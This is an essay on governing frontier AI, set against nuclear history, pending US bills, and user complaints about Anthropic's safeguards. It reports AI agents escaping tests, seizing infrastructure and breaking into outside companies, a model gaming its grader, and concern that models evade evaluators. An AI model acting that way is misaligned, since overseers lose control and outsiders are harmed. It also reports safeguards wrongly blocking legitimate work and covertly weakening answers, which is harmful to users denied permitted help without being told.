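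At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Weeks later Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* argues that Amodei's comparison explains the government's response, because the government would have every incentive to destroy a private company that developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military.

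The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a similar conclusion in 2024: "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise." The journalist Derek Thompson asked Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, why the comparison should hold in almost every respect except private control. Clark said a good example of cooperation between companies and government was Anthropic's work with the US nuclear security agency, which helped the company test its models' knowledge of nuclear technology. He also said that some things should belong to government alone. A superintelligence would presumably be one of them, if it is as dangerous as many of Anthropic's staff believe.

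The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, replies that nobody is qualified to manage the development of superintelligence, and that the Pentagon would be no better than a company. Nuclear history supports this. Governments owned every nuclear weapon during the Cold War, yet one night Soviet sensors indicated that five American missiles were incoming. As Patel recalls, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and broke protocol by not telling his superiors.

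An AI that escaped from a government data centre would be just as dangerous as one that escaped from OpenAI. Taking frontier systems away from companies would therefore lower extinction risk only if the new owner were more careful or slower, and a government racing another country might be neither.

### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 the United States also proposed to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons. Under the Baruch Plan, which it presented to the United Nations, countries would have handed their nuclear technology to an international organisation. This body would have controlled the raw materials and had the sole right to carry out dangerous nuclear work. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), historians attribute the plan's failure to growing hostility between the superpowers, fears for national sovereignty, excessive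 secrecy and American domestic politics. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

Andrea Miotti proposes that only one international institution be allowed to train the largest models. His proposal is close to the Baruch Plan and would face the same difficulty, because a country that is behind has reason to distrust any agreement that halts the race. China's Global Times has already expressed this distrust of Amodei's far milder proposal.

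The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the world's first international nuclear authority, began work in 1957, more than a decade after the war. President Eisenhower had proposed it in 1953. It was meant to spread civilian nuclear technology and keep that technology out of weapons programmes. The historian Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower's proposal was partly an attempt to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its dangers. Sam Altman named the IAEA as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in 2023. An AI agency modelled closely on the IAEA would promote AI as well as police it.

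By the 1960s the superpowers were worried that other countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* cites a document in which Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, predicted that eight more states might have them by 1973. He feared that many others would follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating in earnest in 1965, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections, while the five that had already tested a bomb could keep theirs.

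Four of the eight states on McNamara's list (Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany) have never built a bomb, though nobody can know how many would have built one without the treaty. Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's inspections extraordinarily successful, apart from its failure in Iraq in the late 1980s. They wrote in 2023 that the agency had helped to restrain every country it caught breaking the rules except North Korea. They counted Iran as a success so far, two years before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

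Researchers whom Hatz reviews argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The United States and China have no comparable shared view of AI. Even if they did, a similar treaty would guard against misuse much better than against loss of control. Keeping frontier systems out of more hands should reduce misuse, but loss of control could begin with a single system at a leading developer. Preventing that would require limits on the leading developers themselves, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not limit how many warheads the superpowers could build.

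### Uranium and computer chips

Nuclear inspections work because bombs are hard to develop in secret. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a country needs large industrial plants to produce either. Afina and Lewis point out that these materials have distinctive signatures, so inspectors can detect secret work from tiny traces. If a country tests its bomb, instruments in other countries can detect the explosion.

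The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced computer chip. According to AI Frontiers, a few companies control the supply: Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Developers need thousands of chips to train a frontier model, and they house the chips in data centres about as hard to hide as a nuclear plant. Governments can also coordinate their restrictions on chip sales. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* suggests a parallel with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which countries agree on good practice for exporting nuclear equipment that has both civilian and military uses.

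Chips are harder to track than uranium, however. They aren't radioactive, and AI Frontiers cites reports that smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia's best chips to China. Chinese companies may also learn to make their own.

The computing needed for a given ability is falling too. Dwarkesh estimates that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year. If training costs fell that quickly, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $1 million in three years. The prospect of a two- to fivefold fall alarmed McNamara.

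The biggest difference is that anyone who has a trained model's parameters can copy them in minutes, which is impossible with a bomb. Hatz notes that even supporters of chip controls admit that this has no nuclear parallel and could defeat the controls. Testing a model also produces nothing like a nuclear explosion that would reveal the test to outsiders. OpenAI's dangerous hacking tests of July 2026 came to light because its agents broke into another company.

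One of the studies in Hatz's review nevertheless concludes that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. That seems plausible for the largest training runs over the next few years, but it is much less plausible that chip controls could permanently keep anyone from acquiring a dangerous AI capability. AI Frontiers objects to nuclear-style control because export controls only give a country some time before competitors catch up, though that time may be enough for supporters of pacing.

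### What researchers have learned from the comparison

Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or regulation for lessons about governing AI. Hatz included 43, excluding those that didn't examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth and those that made no recommendations. These rules make sense for collecting lessons, but because of them the review can't show what scholars in general think of the comparison. A three-page paper arguing that the comparison is useless would probably have been excluded.

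The works fall into four problem areas.

| Problem area | Nuclear precedents | Typical lessons for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | Secrecy before 1945; the Baruch Plan | Secrets leak, and a crisis can briefly make radical proposals possible |
| International security | Arms races; deterrence; safety cooperation between rivals | Close competition is dangerous, and sharing safety methods takes trust |
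| International institutions | The IAEA; arms control treaties | Copying the IAEA would not work, but chips may be easier to check than software |
| Safety rules within a country | Nuclear power regulators; accident reporting; liability law | Developers should have to show that risks stay below set limits |

According to Hatz, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) shows that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. Ord therefore rejects plans that leave AI safety work until just before somebody builds a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and there would be little time to do it. This is a problem for Nick Bostrom's advice to move quickly towards superintelligence and then pause before using it, because a developer with a lead of a few months can't safely pause for two years unless its rivals pause too.

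Hatz describes a model of a technology race in which spending more on safety can even increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. A separate proposal adapts the Cold War idea that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed. Countries would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI infrastructure if the rival tried to gain dominance through superintelligence. This might deter a race, but it would also give each side a reason to strike early if it misjudged the other's progress.

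Hatz mainly concludes that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between states and cautionary examples of plans that failed, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Critics who only list the differences miss these uses. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't help a campaigner prove that AI is dangerous. Since the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, its usefulness is not evidence that they are alike.

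The studies of safety rules within a country are the most optimistic, and they rely least on the comparison with atomic weapons. They draw on the regulation of power stations, aviation, medicine and finance. Some recommend requiring developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a fixed limit. This is reasonable for many kinds of accident, but nobody yet knows how to show it for loss of control. The same difficulty arises with the Compton constant.

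### Regulating uses instead of the technology

Dwarkesh thinks AI is less like a bomb than like industrialisation, which changed every part of the economy. The Industrial Revolution also produced terrible weapons, including nuclear ones, but free societies responded by restricting particular weapons and uses, not by letting the government take over any factory it wanted. Dwarkesh would do the same with AI by banning destructive acts such as cyberattacks, whoever or whatever carries them out.

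AI Frontiers makes a similar objection and adds that AI's strategic value depends on how advanced the model is. Even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position in the world, whereas an old AI model gives little advantage over rivals with a newer one. AI might help somebody build a weapon, but so might a physics degree, and governments do not regulate degrees as they regulate weapons.

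Rules about harmful uses address much of the misuse problem, but they work less well against loss of control. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a law against cyberattacks could at most have led to punishment afterwards, which would be too late if the harm were extinction. Dwarkesh's own list of industrial weapons also includes atomic weapons, which governments control long before anyone uses them by restricting the materials.

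Both critics make an exception. Dwarkesh agrees that a private company should not be the only developer, with an insurmountable lead, of an AI that could take over the world. AI Frontiers allows that a superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though it calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. The extinction argument is mostly about such systems. The critics' objections are therefore strong against treating present chatbots as weapons, but much weaker against special rules for a superintelligence, if one is possible.

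Another objection, raised by Dwarkesh, is that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that officials could use them against any model they disliked, such as one that criticised the president's tariffs. The Atomic Energy Act also gave officials some discretion, since the Commission could add materials to its list, but only if they could release substantial energy through a nuclear chain reaction. Physicists could check whether a material met that test, whereas no instrument measures autonomy risk. The best protection is probably to write laws around things that outsiders can verify, such as the size of a training run or the result of a published test, even though these are imperfect measures of danger.

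Wider access to AI may also help people defend themselves, which is not true of atomic weapons. Stratechery argues that the best defence against AI is more AI, and therefore that open models are safer. A hospital, for example, can use AI to find and repair a security flaw before an attacker exploits it, whereas a private atomic bomb would not protect anybody from another one. The argument is less convincing for engineered diseases, which can spread faster than people can make and distribute a vaccine.

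Röhrlich answers critics who say that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI does not. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line was, and governments settled it through long negotiation, so the lack of an obvious line for AI is no reason to give up. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* also defends using the history more loosely, as a warning that unrestrained competition makes unsafe technology spread faster.

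Rejecting the nuclear model doesn't necessarily lead to lighter rules. Afina and Lewis prefer the US Food and Drug Administration as a model, as does AI Frontiers. The agency keeps a new drug off the market until the manufacturer has shown that the drug is safe and effective, so even patients willing to take the risk usually have to wait. An AI regulator with the same powers could burden users far more than a law that copied the IAEA's inspections.

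### What a historical comparison can prove

The Atomic Energy Act shows that a free society can forbid private ownership of a technology, and the IAEA shows that countries can let foreign inspectors into sensitive sites. But there was only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it without the treaty or with a more generous Baruch Plan. It therefore can't show that similar measures would work again, much less how likely AI is to kill everyone.

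The comparison does not support the claim that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. It supports the claim about institutions only in part, for measures such as monitoring large concentrations of chips and reporting accidents. The nuclear system as a whole is a poor model for AI because it depends too much on materials that are hard to make and impossible to copy.

If tests showed that a model would let an ordinary customer kill as many people as an atomic bomb could, nuclear law would be a good precedent for ending private access to it, however strongly customers objected. Nobody would need to estimate the chance of extinction first. The precedent doesn't cover a model that only might lead to something more dangerous later, and most frontier systems are of this kind if the warnings about superintelligence are right.

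For those systems, the 1942 discussion in Berkeley is a better guide than the ban on private bombs. A colleague thought the physicists' project might kill everyone, and they could answer with a calculation. Nuclear history does not show what builders should do when they take such a warning seriously but cannot calculate the answer.

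## What the proposed rules would do

By the first week of December 2026, members of Congress had published several detailed plans for regulating frontier AI, but Congress had passed none. The plans differ mainly in who examines a model, who can stop it, and at what stage. A rule that applies at the wrong stage may burden users without making extinction less likely.

To compare the proposed rules, suppose a large American company trains a new model, and the model breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The escape hurts nobody. The company repairs the test environment, wants its own researchers to start using the model next month, and hopes to sell it three months later. The internal use matters more than the sale for loss of control, because a model can escape from the company's computers or help build a more dangerous successor before it has any customers.

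### The rules that already apply

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary arrangement in which a developer can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order states that this arrangement doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

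In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as mostly voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reports that a White House task force on superintelligence has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. The company in the example would have an auditor by January. But the accord is voluntary, so an auditor who objected to the model would have no legal power to keep it switched off.

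The government has more influence in practice than the order suggests. In June, the administration used export controls to temporarily hold back two Anthropic models. Hashim and colleagues write that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. An informal system like this can burden users as much as a licensing law can, and it gives outsiders no written standard for checking its decisions.

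Trump has nevertheless resisted binding rules. On 14 September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and he has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. His administration has opposed even fairly mild rules. In February it told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that a state bill was "unfixable", although it mainly required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill, written by a Republican, died in the state Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

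California and New York do have binding laws, which require developers to report certain incidents and publish safety frameworks describing how they will manage severe risks. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an incident under these laws must involve either actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. A company might not have to report an escape that harmed nobody and involved no deception.

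The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August. The Commission could therefore keep the company's model out of Europe. It is less clear whether the Commission could act over the failed test, because some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reported in October. That may soon become clearer, as the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins, Bloomberg reported on 4 December.

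### Four bills in Congress

Three of the bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The fourth, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would create a separate department and ban superintelligence.

| Bill | Who examines a model | How the government could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a government licence | An emergency order, if the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
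| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Refusing the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Blocking a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new cabinet-level department | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on other advanced models until the department can review them |

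The FRONTIER Act would restrain the company least. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require the company to report a loss of control to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. If the company had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, it would also have to hire a verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company was controlling its risks, including those from internal use, and the department could order an extra assessment after an incident.

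But the company could start using the model without anyone's permission and sell it as soon as it published a report on the risks. Only an emergency order could stop the company. Breaking the reporting rules would cost up to $1 million a day, which is less than 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing regime requiring companies to obtain government approval before selling an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act instead places the burden of proof on the government, which must find a reason to stop a model. Under the MONITOR Act, users would have to wait for every advanced model, including the safe ones. A licence that applied only at release would also do little about the months in which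 the company's own researchers were using the model.

The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, deals with those months most directly. Government evaluators would test the model against federal safety standards both before the company used it internally and before it went on sale. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, could also limit how quickly a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The company might therefore be able to use its model to write code but not to run the development of its successor.

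The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but having to pay for break-ins would give companies a reason to fix the same weaknesses before they led to a larger disaster.

The effect of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is hard to assess because it depends heavily on how the Act defines superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several of the criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. Some models can already do the first two. If one ability were enough, the ban would cover systems that companies use today. If a system had to have all of them, a company might not learn that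 it had built an illegal system until someone tried and failed to shut it down.

The pause is clearer and would be far more burdensome than a ban on superintelligence alone. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, it would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, until a federal review process is running. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The company in the example would have to stop work on its model, whether or not the escape showed that the model was dangerous.

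The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off its systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents in structured testing. The breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill probably would not have covered it. The bill would not cover the company in the example either.

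The American AI Security Act would require the National Security Agency to review models before release. If the agency didn't finish within 30 days, or 60 with an extension, the company could release the model anyway. This deadline protects users from an indefinite wait, but it would also let dangerous models through if the agency lacked staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) identifies a similar problem with another federal proposal, which would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The paper adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could assess models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

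### Would a report have prevented the Hugging Face breach?

The July breach gives a rough idea of what incident reports might achieve. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that its agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force and OpenAI had classed this as a loss of control, it would have had to tell the government by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Under a 15-day limit, like those in the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's June proposal, the report would have been due on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

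Three days is not long for an official to understand a technical report and decide what to do. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order that took effect as soon as the company received it, but a few questions by phone seem more likely. The duty to report might have had more effect on OpenAI. Its staff resumed testing on 7 July and might have waited if they had known they would have to explain the incident to the government the next day.

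The act's definitions don't specify what counts as a loss of control. OpenAI could have classed agents taking over its own computers as only a failed test. A reporting rule needs a definition that engineers can apply during an incident, such as any unauthorised access by an agent to a system outside its test environment.

### How much risk is acceptable?

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A verifier can therefore find a company's safety measures inadequate without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

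The act's standard for an acceptable model is more troublesome. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This writes the break-even calculation into law, with the same weakness. Suppose a model would bring Americans $100 billion in benefits. At $10 million per life, that would outweigh a chance of extinction of up to about 1 in 34,000. A verifier who put the chance at 1 in 100,000 would have to approve the company's safety measures, while one who put it at 1 in 10,000 would have to reject them, and no existing test could show which verifier was right.

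Government standards, as in the SAFE AI Act, would at least apply equally to every company. The officials setting them would have no better evidence about extinction than the verifiers have, but they could require things outsiders can check, such as a working shutdown mechanism or records of everything an agent did.

The act also defines the "imminent catastrophic risk" behind the emergency power loosely, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". That might include a small chance today of a disaster years from now, though most readers would take the phrase to mean that a disaster is close. Dwarkesh Patel fears that officials would abuse this kind of vagueness. The act does require the Secretary to put the factual basis for a final order in writing and to apply any relevant testing methods that the department has published.

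### If China does not slow down

Dario Amodei supports a slower pace but rejects a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as Common Dreams quotes him. Trump also sees the industry as critical to competing with other countries.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times dismissed Amodei's plan in September, but in November Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better and better AI, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay suggests that some people in Beijing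 take the danger seriously, but it doesn't commit any Chinese company to anything.

Britain hopes to turn such statements into an agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue as president of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Such an agreement might help governments learn from each other's accidents, but it would not slow China down, because none of these aims limits the pace of development.

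China's behaviour matters much more for some rules than for others. An American company loses almost no time by reporting an escape within 72 hours, whereas a pause that lasts until a new department is ready could delay it by a year or more. Suppose American companies account for 80% of the extinction risk from AI and Chinese companies for 20%, and an American rule cuts the American risk by a quarter. The total risk then falls by 20%. If the rule also led Chinese companies to race, and this raised the risk from them by half, the total would still fall by 10%. But if each country had started with half of the risk, the same changes would raise the total by 12.5%. The objection is therefore strongest against a long pause when Chinese developers are close behind.

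### Models that anyone can copy

A licensing rule can apply to an open-weight model only until its developer publishes it. The FRONTIER Act lists publishing a model's parameters among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. After publication, an emergency order would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, but not everyone who had a copy. Congress has even less control over models from abroad. One pending bill would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, but people could still run them on other devices.

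Thresholds based on computing power add to the problem. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets the regulator raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell tenfold every year, developers could almost immediately match the abilities of the smallest model covered today while staying below that threshold. In about a year, they could do so while staying below the Sanders–Casar threshold too.

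Supporters of the rules can reply that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models. If evaluators found that one of these models could help make a pathogen, governments would have some time to improve the screening of DNA orders before smaller models could do the same. This is a good argument about misuse, but nobody has an equivalent defence to prepare against a superintelligence. A permanent solution would also have to cover small models, which would burden far more people.

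### Passing the test without being safe

Developers could also train their models to pass the regulator's tests, possibly without intending to. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied had learned to do whatever it predicted its grader would reward. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

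Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, expects any fixed set of rules to fail because AI changes too quickly. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he recommends a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the FRONTIER Act, which follows this approach, a verifier could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or the models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But companies would choose their own verifiers, so a lenient one might attract more business. The Act's July text also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which removes much of the accountability Freedman wants.

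The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators would be harder to fool than a standard test. A model can learn to behave well in a test, but it has more difficulty doing so through months of ordinary work while somebody reads the records. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion through this kind of review. But evaluators can only find what a model has already done, so they might not detect one that was waiting to misbehave until it had more power.

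### Rules that arrive too late

The bills would take effect slowly. If Congress enacted the July version of the FRONTIER Act on 1 February 2027, large developers would have until February 2028 to publish compliant safety frameworks. The Commerce Department would have until the end of July 2027 to write rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest companies would have a year from the first licence to hire one, so independent assessments might not start until August 2028. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect at about the same time, 18 months after enactment, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

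In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin argues that limits on AI building its own successors must be in place within three to nine months, because AI might be able to do nearly all of that work by the summer of 2027. If that forecast is right, only the emergency powers would be ready in time. If it is wrong by a few years, it would be reasonable to take 18 months to prepare better standards.

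Congress may also fail to pass anything. Obernolte called its handling of AI bills "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but Trump could veto their bills. To override a veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

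California could act sooner. Its outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, has recommended that the state be able to order emergency shutdowns, put major companies under continuous independent oversight and cap the computing power a company devotes to AI research done by AI. The cap would directly restrict how the company in the example uses its model before selling it. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor has promised to follow through.

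A weak federal law could undo this. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, so it might have increased the danger by blocking stricter state rules. Trahan's revision would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue it expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption.

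A new group called Irreplaceable is calling for a halt to all frontier development, which its director told AP would give Congress time to write good laws. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to the Claims Journal, the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

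A court order would not need Trump's signature. But without a threshold or safety standard from a legislature, the judge would have to decide which models to halt and when work could resume. Warnings from company leaders are evidence that those leaders take the danger seriously, but they give a judge little help with either question. California's attorney general has brought a narrower case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks. A court can decide that case without estimating the chance of extinction, because the attacks have already happened.

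## Users' complaints about restricted AI models

Restrictions on people's use of frontier models drew public complaints in four episodes between April and July 2026, while Congress was debating its bills. Anthropic's safeguards caused two of them, and the US government caused the other two. Both mostly cited the risk of misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and neither cited extinction. Anthropic came closest to citing a fear of losing control of AI when it limited help with AI research on the grounds that speeding up AI development could be dangerous.

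The complaints are therefore weak evidence of how users would respond to a law openly meant to prevent extinction. They are better evidence of what people lose when models are restricted, and of which features of a restriction make them angry.

### False positives in Claude Opus 4.7

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, it added safeguards that automatically blocked cybersecurity requests it considered high-risk. Anthropic was offering a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations and wanted to try the safeguards on a weaker model first, so Opus 4.7 customers were in effect helping to test them for a later product. Security professionals with a legitimate need could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* (2026).

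SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* mentions more than 30 reports in April from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that the safeguards had flagged harmless work. Examples included Russian prompts, cybersecurity teaching materials and computational research in structural biology. Some customers already had Anthropic's approval for security work, but the safeguards did not recognise it when those customers used the model through their own software.

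Users of Cursor, a code editor that works with models from several companies, had the same trouble. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, one developer wrote that after a few weeks on an internal project with the previous model, Opus 4.6, the new model blocked every action and they could not switch back. In another thread, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, Cursor replied that it was seeing "a lot of false positives on legit code" and suggested trying a different model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker could also switch models, so a strict safeguard on one company's model offers little protection if a rival's model is equally capable and less strict.

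Some false positives are unavoidable because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a safeguard catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It will block about 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. Even if it wrongly blocked only 0.1% of harmless requests, it would still block about 100 for every harmful one it stopped.

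Anthropic also blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a safety margin. Somebody who gets slightly past the safeguard then reaches only harmless material. Better software can narrow the margin, but as long as Anthropic keeps one, it will turn away some people who have done nothing wrong.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Claude Mythos 5 with more safeguards. When a user asked for help with certain tasks in cybersecurity or biology, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

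Anthropic disclosed in Claude Fable's system card, a 319-page report on the model's abilities and risks, that Fable would give weaker answers to requests for help with building frontier language models, without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage. The methods for weakening answers included changing the user's prompt and steering the model's internal processing. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

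The original passage justified the limits by citing recent models' ability to speed up their own development. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says the company doesn't want to help other developers build systems as risky as its own but with weaker safeguards, and admits that the company is uncertain how severe this danger is. The worry resembles the one behind Dario Amodei's later proposals for pacing, but Anthropic did not name extinction as the reason. Whatever Anthropic's motive, the limits also hindered its competitors.

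*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled to lose access to the best tools in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared it would hold back people developing AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

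Andrew Ng, who formerly led the Google Brain research team, accused Anthropic of using safety arguments to hinder potential competitors. The whole field, including Anthropic, had benefited from research that Google Brain published freely. Ng asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools. But he thought Fable's restrictions on hacking and biological weapons seemed well justified.

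Anthropic apologised the day after the release and then made the limits visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, as they did in cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the limits. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, and that takes longer to build. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Making the limits visible therefore meant more false positives, at least for a while. The restriction itself remained, although Willison wanted Anthropic to drop it entirely.

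Fable's other safeguards affected far more people. Anthropic admitted at launch that they were "stricter than would be ideal". According to early Anthropic figures reported by Tech Jack Solutions, they switched users to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Some users were affected much more than others, because Anthropic had launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. It blocked them because the model could give real help to somebody developing a biological weapon.

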